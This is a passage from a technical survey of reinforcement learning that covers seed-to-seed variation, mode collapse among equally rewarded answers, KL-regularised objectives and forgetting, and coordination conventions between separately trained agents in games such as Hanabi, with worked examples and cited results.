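Experiments don't always separate these two causes. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built simulated robot tasks that record a safety cost separately from the reward. In one, a humanoid earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost when its body rises above a set height. They trained it on the reward alone, using two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. The PPO policy stayed within the cost limit and the SAC policy exceeded it. This shows that the choice of algorithm can affect an outcome the reward ignores. However, the two policies were not matched on reward, and in these tasks a higher reward usually brings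 a higher cost.

### A policy chooses its own training data

A policy generates its own training data, so what it can learn depends on what it already does. If the robot settles early on going right and then up, it collects no information about the top-left corner, and a large bonus placed there would never affect its training. Tirinzoni and colleagues describe this problem formally. If two environments differ only in places that the first one's optimal policies never visit, a learner following those policies can't tell the environments apart, even if the second offers something better there. The learner has to try actions that seem worse to find out which environment it is in.

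An early difference between runs can therefore sustain itself. Suppose training samples 16 attempts at a problem and rewards the correct ones. A policy with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has an 81% chance of producing at least one correct attempt to learn from. A policy with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt has only a 1.6% chance of producing one, so it usually learns nothing from the problem and is no better at it the next time.

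In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (O'Keeffe, 2026), an agent learned to solve equations step by step from a set of 10,000. Runs with the same code, data and settings solved either between 27% and 91% of the held-out test equations or at most 10%. During training, the successful runs' correct solutions were spread fairly evenly over four types of equation that need a change of variables, with about 10% from the easiest type. The stalled runs got at least 85% of their correct solutions from the easiest type and almost none from those four types.

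O'Keeffe looked for other explanations, such as neurons that had stopped responding or internal representations that no longer distinguished the types of equation, and found no evidence for them. The pattern is consistent with a policy getting stuck because of its own data, but it doesn't prove that the data was the cause, since a run that stalled for some unknown reason would also end up solving mostly easy equations. A new way of choosing practice equations, meant to keep the agent from getting stuck, had a positive effect that was too small to be statistically significant.

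### Runs that earn different rewards

Because of this feedback, separate runs of reinforcement learning may end at different rewards, whereas separate runs of supervised training usually end at similar losses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, then divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave p = 0.0016, as if they came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a large difference is easier to find than that p-value suggests. But the paper's other results also varied widely. With PPO, for example, the 95% interval for the mean return on HalfCheetah ran from 1,920 to 4,165.

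Faster simulators have since made it possible to measure this variation over more runs. Tomilin and colleagues used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the mean final score, averaging the results over eight algorithms and over reward and cost. The interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the two easiest tasks but still about 30% on the three hardest, which implies that single runs on the hardest tasks typically differed from the mean by 40% or more. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 and understated the variation.

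Equal reward can also mean that every run failed. This can happen on tasks where runs either succeed or fail, with little in between. In MountainCar, for example, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a run that never reaches the top scores −200. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) tested a learning algorithm on this task that a language model had helped to design. Eight of ten seeds solved the task, with scores between −121 and −154, and the other two scored −200. With the standard algorithm, all ten seeds scored exactly −200.

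Success rates vary between runs even without feedback between policy and data. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) examined offline reinforcement learning, where every run learns from one fixed dataset. In its four environments, the average variance of the success rate between seeds ranged from 0.0025 to 0.0043. The paper describes this as small, which it is compared with the differences between settings that it studies, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points.

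### Language models with similar scores

Recent results for language models show much less variation. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs training a 35-billion-weight model on machine-learning tasks averaged a 47.9% success rate, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and found standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points for models with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 points for those with 7 billion. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), three runs gave a margin of error of 0.02 for the performance that training would eventually reach.

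The runs probably agree partly because they start from a model that can already do much of the task, so they all get useful rewards from the beginning. The three *MLToolBench* runs began from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, and the paper notes that its figures cover only the variation from the reinforcement learning stage. Repeating the earlier stages could add more variation. Three runs can also agree by luck, as three did on two of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks.

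Language models therefore allow a fairer comparison of equal-reward policies, and some of their behaviour still varies. *QLPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model three times with GRPO, a common policy-gradient method. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Average response length was 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076. Relative to the mean, length varied about 16 times as much as accuracy. A reward based only on the answer does not depend directly on response length.

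How much a model relies on its written reasoning may also vary between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with a reward for accuracy and measured how much their behaviour depended on the reasoning they wrote. Three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign varied. The differences between seeds were larger than the difference between this reward and one that explicitly encouraged faithful reasoning. With only one run per reward, a researcher could easily have mistaken an effect of the seed for an effect of the reward.

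Similar reward in training doesn't guarantee similar reward in a later test either. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents to reach various target squares on an eight-by-eight grid. Two agents trained with different random seeds had success rates of 39% and 40% over all of training, and 53% and 50% near the end. In evaluation, the first reached its targets 67% of the time and the second 43%.

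### Identical actions, different internals

All these policies differ in what they do, but policies can also take identical actions for different internal reasons. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) treats this as a separate phenomenon. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used "Rashomon effect" to mean the existence of many models that fit the same data equally well while relying on different variables. The 2025 paper applies the term to policies that learned from the same data and behave identically on the task, but differ internally by some chosen measure.

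The robots that take different routes across the grid don't behave identically, because they visit different squares. Watching two policies succeed equally often isn't enough to show that they do, because chance affects each episode. Gross and colleagues instead used a program that starts from the initial situation, follows every outcome that could result from a policy's actions, and records the probability of each. Two policies behave identically if these records are the same. The records omit situations that the policy never reaches, so two policies with the same records may still choose different actions there.

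The experiment used a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Gross and colleagues calculated an optimal policy and trained 100 networks to imitate it, each from a different seed. Of these, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. To compare them internally, the researchers ranked each network's inputs, such as fuel and position, by how strongly small changes in each input affected its output. Many of the 82 had different rankings.

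They then gave five of the identical policies more jobs than in training. The table shows the probability, in per cent, of completing them all.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 87.5 | 17.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 |

An optimal policy completes all the jobs every time, even when there are ten. One of the network's inputs is the number of jobs done, so after the fifth job the network probably receives values that never appeared in training, and the training data did not determine how it should respond to them. Gross and colleagues did not test whether the differences in ranking caused the differences in performance, and they leave that question to later work.

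The taxis learned by imitation, a form of supervised training, because the definition requires every policy to be trained on the same data. Agents that learn from their own actions normally don't meet that requirement, since each collects different experience. Gross and colleagues suggest offline reinforcement learning as one solution. Another is to remove parts of a single trained network while keeping its behaviour the same.

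## How reinforcement learning selects among equally rewarded policies

Two equally correct answers earn the same reward, so which one training favours depends on the probabilities the model starts with and on how each update changes them. An example with three answers is small enough to work out exactly.

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, which earn a reward of 1, and one wrong answer, C, which earns 0. Before reinforcement learning, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Every policy that never answers C earns full reward.

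### The optimum with a KL penalty

Preference training commonly maximises

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out the standard solution. Define a policy

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging gives

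E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum.

In the example, the optimum is about (0.44, 0.29, 0.27) when β is 1 and (0.6, 0.4, 0.00005) when β is 0.1. Weakening the penalty nearly removes the wrong answer but leaves A and B in the ratio 3:2, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that any two answers with equal reward keep their original ratio, whatever the value of β. They also keep it if the penalty uses the other direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), although the optimum then has a different formula and is about (0.42, 0.28, 0.29) when β is 1.

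Mode collapse is the concentration of a policy on one of several equally rewarded answers. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual objective, which combines reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, can make a collapsed policy optimal. If answers A and B earn the same reward, but the starting model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.0003, A is still 1,000 times as likely as B at the optimum. Small differences in reward can also cause collapse when β, the weight on the penalty, is low. When β is 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

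In the main example, where neither situation applies, the optimal policy's right answers are exactly as varied as the starting model's. So if training with equal rewards makes a model's right answers less varied, this optimum can't be the reason.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of correct answers that the starting model considers unlikely. With β at 0.1, raising the reward for B from 1 to 1.04 makes A and B equally likely at the optimum. In their experiments, the method made the outputs of language models and molecule-design models more varied without lowering their quality.

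### How updates change the ratio

Without a KL penalty, every mixture of A and B is optimal, so the updates alone determine the result. Consider a softmax policy, which stores a score z for each answer and gives the answer a probability proportional to eᶻ. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact update for a single decision:

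zᵢ ← zᵢ + η pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Here pᵢ is the current probability of answer i and r̄ is the current expected reward, which starts at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises A's score by 0.015 and B's by 0.010, and lowers C's by 0.025. A gains more than B because the policy gives answer A more often, so training reinforces it more often.

Natural policy gradient is a variant that corrects for how strongly each score affects the probabilities. The correction cancels the factor pᵢ:

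zᵢ ← zᵢ + η (rᵢ − r̄)

Both right answers now gain 0.05, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3:2 for the whole run. If s is the sum of the learning rates so far, the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(s r). This policy is optimal under a KL penalty of strength 1/s, so natural policy gradient passes through the policies that are optimal as the penalty gradually weakens.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the ordinary update. With very small steps, the ratio between two answers changes according to

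d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B

where a is the advantage, the answer's reward minus r̄. Both right answers have an advantage of p_C, the probability of being wrong, so the right-hand side equals p_C (p_A − p_B). Whichever right answer is ahead therefore pulls further ahead. Solving the equations for the example gives the table below, which assumes a learning rate of 0.1.

| Success rate | Probability of A | Probability of B | Chance that two right answers differ | Steps |
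|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.43 | about 90 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.29 | about 660 |
| 99.9% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.13 | about 5,600 |

The drift slows as the probability of success nears 1, because p_C is one of its factors. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than 1/t after t steps. In the example, the ratio of A to B eventually grows without limit in proportion to √t, but reaching 100 to 1 would take about 360,000 steps. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a single prompt, this speeds up the later steps without changing the sequence of policies that training passes through.

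Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected return makes collapse inevitable. With equal rewards, the ratio grows more slowly than the exponential rate they describe, because the advantage fades as the policy improves. A KL penalty also changes where training ends, though they argue that it only opposes the collapse. Once the ratio exceeds 3:2, the penalty lowers A's net reward below B's, so the ratio returns to 3:2 if training continues for long enough. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, simulated a choice among 100 actions in which two separate groups earned equal reward. GRPO covered both groups whenever the KL penalty was above zero.

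Starting probabilities can affect which answer training favours even when rewards differ. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. At first, the second-best answer's score rises 4.4 times as fast as the best answer's. Exact gradient steps still eventually reach the best answer, but a run that stops early may favour the second-best.

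Sinha and colleagues tested their account on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained using GRPO with a bonus for random actions found both destinations early on, but ended up choosing the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. The number of paths alone doesn't explain this, because a policy that chose uniformly among all 42 paths would reach the other destination one time in six.

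Their remedy is to divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome. At the start of the three-answer example, this raises B's score faster than A's, and training settles at (0.5, 0.5, 0). On three reasoning tasks with many valid answers, a language model trained this way produced 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid answers, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% after ordinary GRPO. The method requires recognising when two outputs are the same outcome and estimating that outcome's probability from a small group of samples. It also makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so an answer that earns 0.5 remains half as likely as one that earns 1.

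### The preference for high entropy

Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict mode collapse. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. In an actor-critic method, a second model (the critic) estimates future reward, and the policy (the actor) learns from those estimates. Hu and colleagues studied a simple version with no regulariser and no added exploration. They proved that, with high probability, every policy along the way satisfies

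KL(π̄ ‖ π) ≤ log k + 1/(1 − γ)²

where k is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The policy π̄ chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in every situation. The divergence is infinite if π entirely gives up an optimal action that π̄ uses, so the method never does so.

The update and the starting point explain the apparent conflict. When each situation has its own scores, Hu and colleagues' update is the natural policy gradient, which preserves the ratios between the probabilities of equally good actions. Their scores all start at zero, so equally good actions start equally likely and stay that way. In the three-answer example, a uniform start would lead to (0.5, 0.5, 0), but the example's own starting policy leads to (0.6, 0.4, 0). The update preserves any initial preference between equally good actions, and a pretrained language model starts with strong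 preferences.

Ordinary policy gradient would also preserve an exact tie if it used exact gradients. Real training estimates gradients from samples, and the sampling noise soon makes one answer slightly more probable. The feedback then widens the gap.

The bound is also too loose to guarantee useful variety. With two actions and a γ of 0.9, it is about 101, which allows one of two optimal actions to have a probability of 10⁻⁸⁸. All these calculations give each answer its own score, whereas a neural network shares its weights among answers and prompts. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether large models collapse.

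### Fewer ways of being right

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench to measure this. Its problems have many valid solutions, and a program both checks an answer and identifies which solution it is. There are five kinds of problem, including colouring a graph, writing Python code and reaching a target number by arithmetic. Rewording an answer doesn't count as a new solution.

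The researchers measured diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. Counting distinct correct answers would be misleading, because a model that is right more often produces more of them even if the relative probabilities of those answers haven't changed. In the three-answer example, the KL-penalised optimum keeps this measure at its starting value of 0.48, while ordinary policy gradient lowers it.

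d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion weights, on each kind of problem with three reinforcement learning methods and five seeds. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of problem and method. Before training on the Python problems, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way. They attribute this to the same feedback as Sinha and colleagues do, and prove that binary rewards alone do not favour concentration. They add that a rare solution is hard to recover because it seldom appears among the samples used for training.

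Seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, showed little variety. On the three easier levels they answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, but two correct answers to the same question differed only 23% of the time. The most varied model with fewer than two billion weights answered 27% correctly, and its correct answers differed 57% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the harder graph problems on all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at a problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. Many of the Python problems have several hundred valid solutions, but even 512 attempts at each produced only one to four of them.

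The Qwen experiment measures the effect of reinforcement learning more directly, because it compares the same model before and after that training. The leading models had also been through pretraining and other fine-tuning, any of which could have narrowed their answers. Different models tended to settle on different solutions, so the combined answers of two models covered more solutions than either model alone.

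To prevent the collapse, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training the model on all of them equally. This replay loss is a form of cross-entropy, so it restores a constraint that reward lacks. In the three-answer example, once the model had found both A and B, replay would pull it towards using them equally.

Adding replay to existing methods improved both accuracy and diversity across all five kinds of problem and three small models. Averaged over the five kinds, replay also did better than eight other training methods. It needs no additional samples, but it adds a training update and can't preserve a solution the model has never found.

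### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of a model's answers and still change the model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models forget less of their earlier abilities with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. It proposes that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

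They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they did many runs of reinforcement learning and of supervised fine-tuning with different settings, then compared how much earlier ability the best runs kept at the same performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and no KL penalty, left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance only by losing some of them.

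To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task from handwritten digits. Any label with the same parity as the pictured digit counted as correct, so "2" was a correct answer for a picture of an 8. They first trained a network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. The KL divergence from the network before fine-tuning, measured only on the digits, predicted this forgetting with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). No measure of how much the weights changed had an R² above 0.58. In language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

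They also worked out the ideal labels, which are always correct but stay as close as possible to the starting network's probabilities. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned network matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. This balance therefore depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm.

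The three-answer example shows how far reinforcement learning can be from the ideal. The table gives KL(π ‖ π₀) for several policies.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B and C | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Same ratio as the start | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.69 |
| Equal mixture | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary policy gradient at 99.9% success | 0.927, 0.072, 0.001 | 0.97 |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 1.20 |
| Always B | 0, 1, 0 | 1.61 |

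The closest fully successful policy in KL divergence is (0.6, 0.4, 0), so a policy that has collapsed onto one answer is not KL-minimal. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient converges to the KL-minimal solution when training is modelled as two alternating steps. The first step removes the wrong answers from the current policy and rescales the rest, which gives (0.6, 0.4, 0). The second fits the policy to that target. If the fit is exact, training reaches the KL-minimal policy in one round.

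An ordinary update takes one small step towards the target. That step raises A's score more than B's, so the next target contains more of A. The theorem allows imperfect fits only if their errors add up to a finite total. In the example the errors fall like 1/t, so their total grows without limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not reach the exact minimum either, because the policies they can represent don't have the structure the proof assumes.

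The experimental finding can hold even if reinforcement learning doesn't reach the equally rewarded policy closest to the starting model. In the example, the policy that has drifted towards A is still closer to the start than one trained on labels that are all A or all B. RL's Razor is therefore better supported as a comparison with training on typical supervised labels than as a description of which policy reinforcement learning reaches. In the mathematics and chemistry experiments, the supervised answers came from other language models, which makes a large divergence from the starting model more likely.

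The claims also use the KL divergence in different directions.

| Claim | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Usual penalty in preference training | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
| Theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
| Their best predictor of forgetting | KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
| Bound of Hu and colleagues | KL(π̄ ‖ π) |

KL(π₀ ‖ π) is infinite for every policy that never answers C, so it can't rank the fully successful policies. At a success rate of 99%, it is 1.61 if A and B keep their 3:2 ratio, 1.69 under ordinary policy gradient and 2.66 if B's probability has fallen to 0.001. Both directions of KL are lowest at the original ratio, but KL(π₀ ‖ π) grows without limit as the probability of either answer approaches zero. In the toy task, it predicted forgetting only slightly better than KL(π ‖ π₀), which had an R² of 0.93.

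### Whether a model's own samples are enough

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the bias to on-policy data, meaning outputs that the current model generates during training. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained the model on its own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. Adding wrong answers to supervised training did not make it behave like GRPO.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits on-policy data, not the KL penalty, with reducing forgetting. Supervised training could reduce forgetting substantially if the model generated new examples at every epoch, but examples generated only by the starting model were not enough. This appears to conflict with RL's Razor, because the starting model's correct answers already follow the KL-minimal distribution. One possible explanation is that repeated training on a few sampled answers moves the model towards those particular answers.

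*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that on-policy data don't guarantee a small divergence from the starting model. It studies on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees extra information, such as a correct answer, and acts as a teacher, scoring each token the student writes. The paper compares the result with the KL-minimal policy at the same success rate, which would be (0.54, 0.36, 0.1) for a 90% success rate in the three-answer example. It proves that the student's target is further from the starting model than the KL-minimal policy is whenever the teacher's preferences differ from that policy's.

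Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that this kind of training can favour the likelier answer even at its optimum. Suppose the teacher sees A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and gives 0.9 to the answer it has seen and 0.05 to the other right one. Without a KL penalty, the optimal student has a ratio of

(0.9 / 0.05)^(0.6 − 0.4) ≈ 1.78

instead of 1.5. If the improved student then becomes the teacher, the ratio rises again. In their experiments with paths through a graph, self-distilled models were usually right on the first attempt, but further attempts solved few additional problems.

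*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers is often accompanied by forgetting, and frequently lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. This is compatible with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that there is less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised training, not that there is none. They leave open how their results extend to the largest models and why a large divergence on a new task should damage old abilities.

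### Unseen starting points

Updates can also affect behaviour in situations where training never starts. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied this in a system whose state is a list of numbers x, which changes at each step by

x ← Ax + Bu, with u = Kx

The matrices A and B describe the system, and K is the controller that training adjusts. In this setting, the cost is the sum of the squared entries of the state x over a fixed number of steps. If the initial states used in training don't cover every direction, infinitely many controllers reach the lowest cost on those states but can respond differently to others.

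Suppose policy gradient trains a controller for a system whose state is two numbers. Without control, each step swaps the numbers, and every training episode starts at (1, 0) and lasts two steps. A controller is optimal if it sends (1, 0) straight to (0, 0), whatever it does from (0, 1). Early in training, the imperfect controller lets the system pass through (0, 1), so it also learns to reduce the state from there. If B is the identity matrix and training takes very small gradient steps from K = 0, the final controller sends (0, 1) to about (0.75, 0). The squared error is 0.57, compared with 1 for no control.

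If the uncontrolled system leaves the numbers unchanged, a run from (1, 0) never visits (0, 1), so the controller learns nothing about it in training. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that performance from unseen starts depends on how much the system explores from the training starts. Under some conditions, performance from unseen starts can be perfect. For randomly generated systems, they expect some improvement over a controller that ignores the unseen directions, and experiments with non-linear systems and neural network controllers showed a similar effect.

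This differs from least squares, where gradient descent from zero finds the smallest solution that fits the data. In the swapping system, the smallest optimal controller does nothing at (0, 1), but policy gradient learns a partial correction there. They differ because a controller's early mistakes determine which states it learns from.

### Simple policies before complex ones

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, apply singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with regret, which is the highest possible expected return minus the policy's own. They then define a distribution over weights that favours low regret, and prove that the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of nearly-as-good weights shrinks around a solution, governs where that distribution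 concentrates. To leading order, and with the scale factor on regret set to 1, it favours the region with the smallest value of

nG + λ log n

where n is the number of episodes, G is the regret and λ is the coefficient.

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a regret of 0.01 and a coefficient of 40. The simple policy is favoured up to about 2,600 episodes, and the complex one after that. If two policies have equal regret, the one with the lower coefficient is always favoured. This rule wouldn't settle the choice between A and B. If the probabilities themselves are the parameters, regret equals p_C, and every mixture of A and B has the same coefficient.

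The theory predicts that training moves in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Elliott and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to find cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random square in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally to go directly to the cheese wherever it was. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated coefficient rose.

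The match is encouraging because the theory describes an idealised form of Bayesian learning, while the agent learned by policy gradient. But the successive policies had different regrets, so the experiment tests the trade-off between reward and complexity. It does not show whether policy gradient tends to find the simpler of two policies with equal reward.

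## Agents with equal reward that act differently

When two answers earn the same reward, small early differences between training runs can decide which one a policy learns. Which one it learns may not matter if the policy works alone, but it does matter if the policy has to cooperate with a partner that learned the other answer, or if it encounters a situation where only one of the answers is still right.

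### Private conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to introduce zero-shot coordination, the problem of getting a high score with a partner that the agent has never practised with. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they earn 1 if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. An agent that trains with a copy of itself, which is called self-play, learns to choose one particular lever every time and earns 1. There are ten such policies, and all are optimal. But agents from separate runs match only one time in ten, so their average score together, called the cross-play score, is 0.1.

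The same problem arises in Hanabi, a much harder game. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and the players try to build a stack of cards in order for each of five colours. A perfect score is 25. A player can use a turn to give a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Because each hint uses up a turn, agents learn to give hints arbitrary extra meanings. In one pairing of separately trained agents, the first used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card".

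Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network architectures and three seeds. SAD is a strong self-play method. The prediction task also trains the agent to judge whether its own cards are playable.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
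| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 and don't predict the differences in cross-play. The seed doesn't explain the whole gap, because most of the pairs also had different architectures. One earlier self-play agent, which the researchers had picked for its good cross-play, scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed.

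### Other-Play

Other-Play changes the training objective so that arbitrary conventions stop paying. It relies on the symmetries of the game, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Instead of the reward with an exact copy, the agent maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the expected return, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a symmetry chosen at random.

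Suppose one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 and the others still give 1. The nine better levers are interchangeable, so if an agent always chooses one of them, φ can move its partner's choice to any of the nine, and the agent gets 0.11 on average. No relabelling affects the 0.9 lever, so an agent that always chooses it gets 0.9 every time. Other-Play therefore selects the lever that ordinary self-play avoids. In Hanabi, the symmetries are permutations of the colours. Each player sees the colours through its own random permutation in every training game, so a hint about blue can't acquire a meaning that a hint about red lacks.

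Other-Play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with each type of agent, averaging 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The person with the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, and the person with the self-play agent scored higher on three. The sample was small, and the players weren't experts.

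Some conventions survive relabelling, such as agreeing that a hint about any colour means "play your fifth card". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler case, with two levers and two rounds. Players who match in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule is optimal under Other-Play, but an agent that repeats will always fail in the second round when paired with one that switches.

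The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by learning transformations that turn one good policy into another equally good one. These include all the game's own symmetries and usually others. Agents from separate runs coordinated better when trained with them than when trained with the game's symmetries alone.

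Real partners might also come from different programmers, who would implement the same method slightly differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. They trained 176 policies from 22 versions of the program and kept the 11 versions that played well enough with themselves. Average cross-play was 4.89 between seeds of the same version and 4.85 between versions. Changing the code made no measurable difference beyond changing the seed, at least for this method in this game.

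### Agreement with other runs and with people

A simpler remedy is to reward the policy for staying random during training. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* with a two-player game that has three actions. The players earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Self-play settles on the first or second action, and a large group of agents trained this way would average 0 when paired with one another. But against a partner who chooses at random, the first two actions each earn 1/3 on average and the third earns 1. A policy with enough entropy therefore favours the third action, and it will choose that action every time if it always takes its most probable action after training.

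Forkel and colleagues prove that in any cooperative game of this general type, training with a large enough entropy bonus leads to the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all the symmetries. The proof assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a separate score for each action in each situation. The shared policy can also be a bad one, as in Yokai, where an entropy bonus large enough to make all seeds agree led to extremely poor play.

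In Hanabi, the method worked almost perfectly between agents trained from different seeds, but later tests with other partners gave different results. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired agents with bots trained on records of human games and with a bot that follows conventions written down by human players. The table includes Off-Belief Learning, a method that restricts how agents may interpret each other's past actions.

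| Method | Self-play | Other runs | Human-trained bots | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| PPO guided by a program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High entropy removed nearly all the differences between seeds but did not improve the agents' play with the human-trained bots. All the runs had learned the same way of playing, which differed from how people play. Good cross-play between seeds is therefore necessary for coordinating with strangers but far from sufficient.

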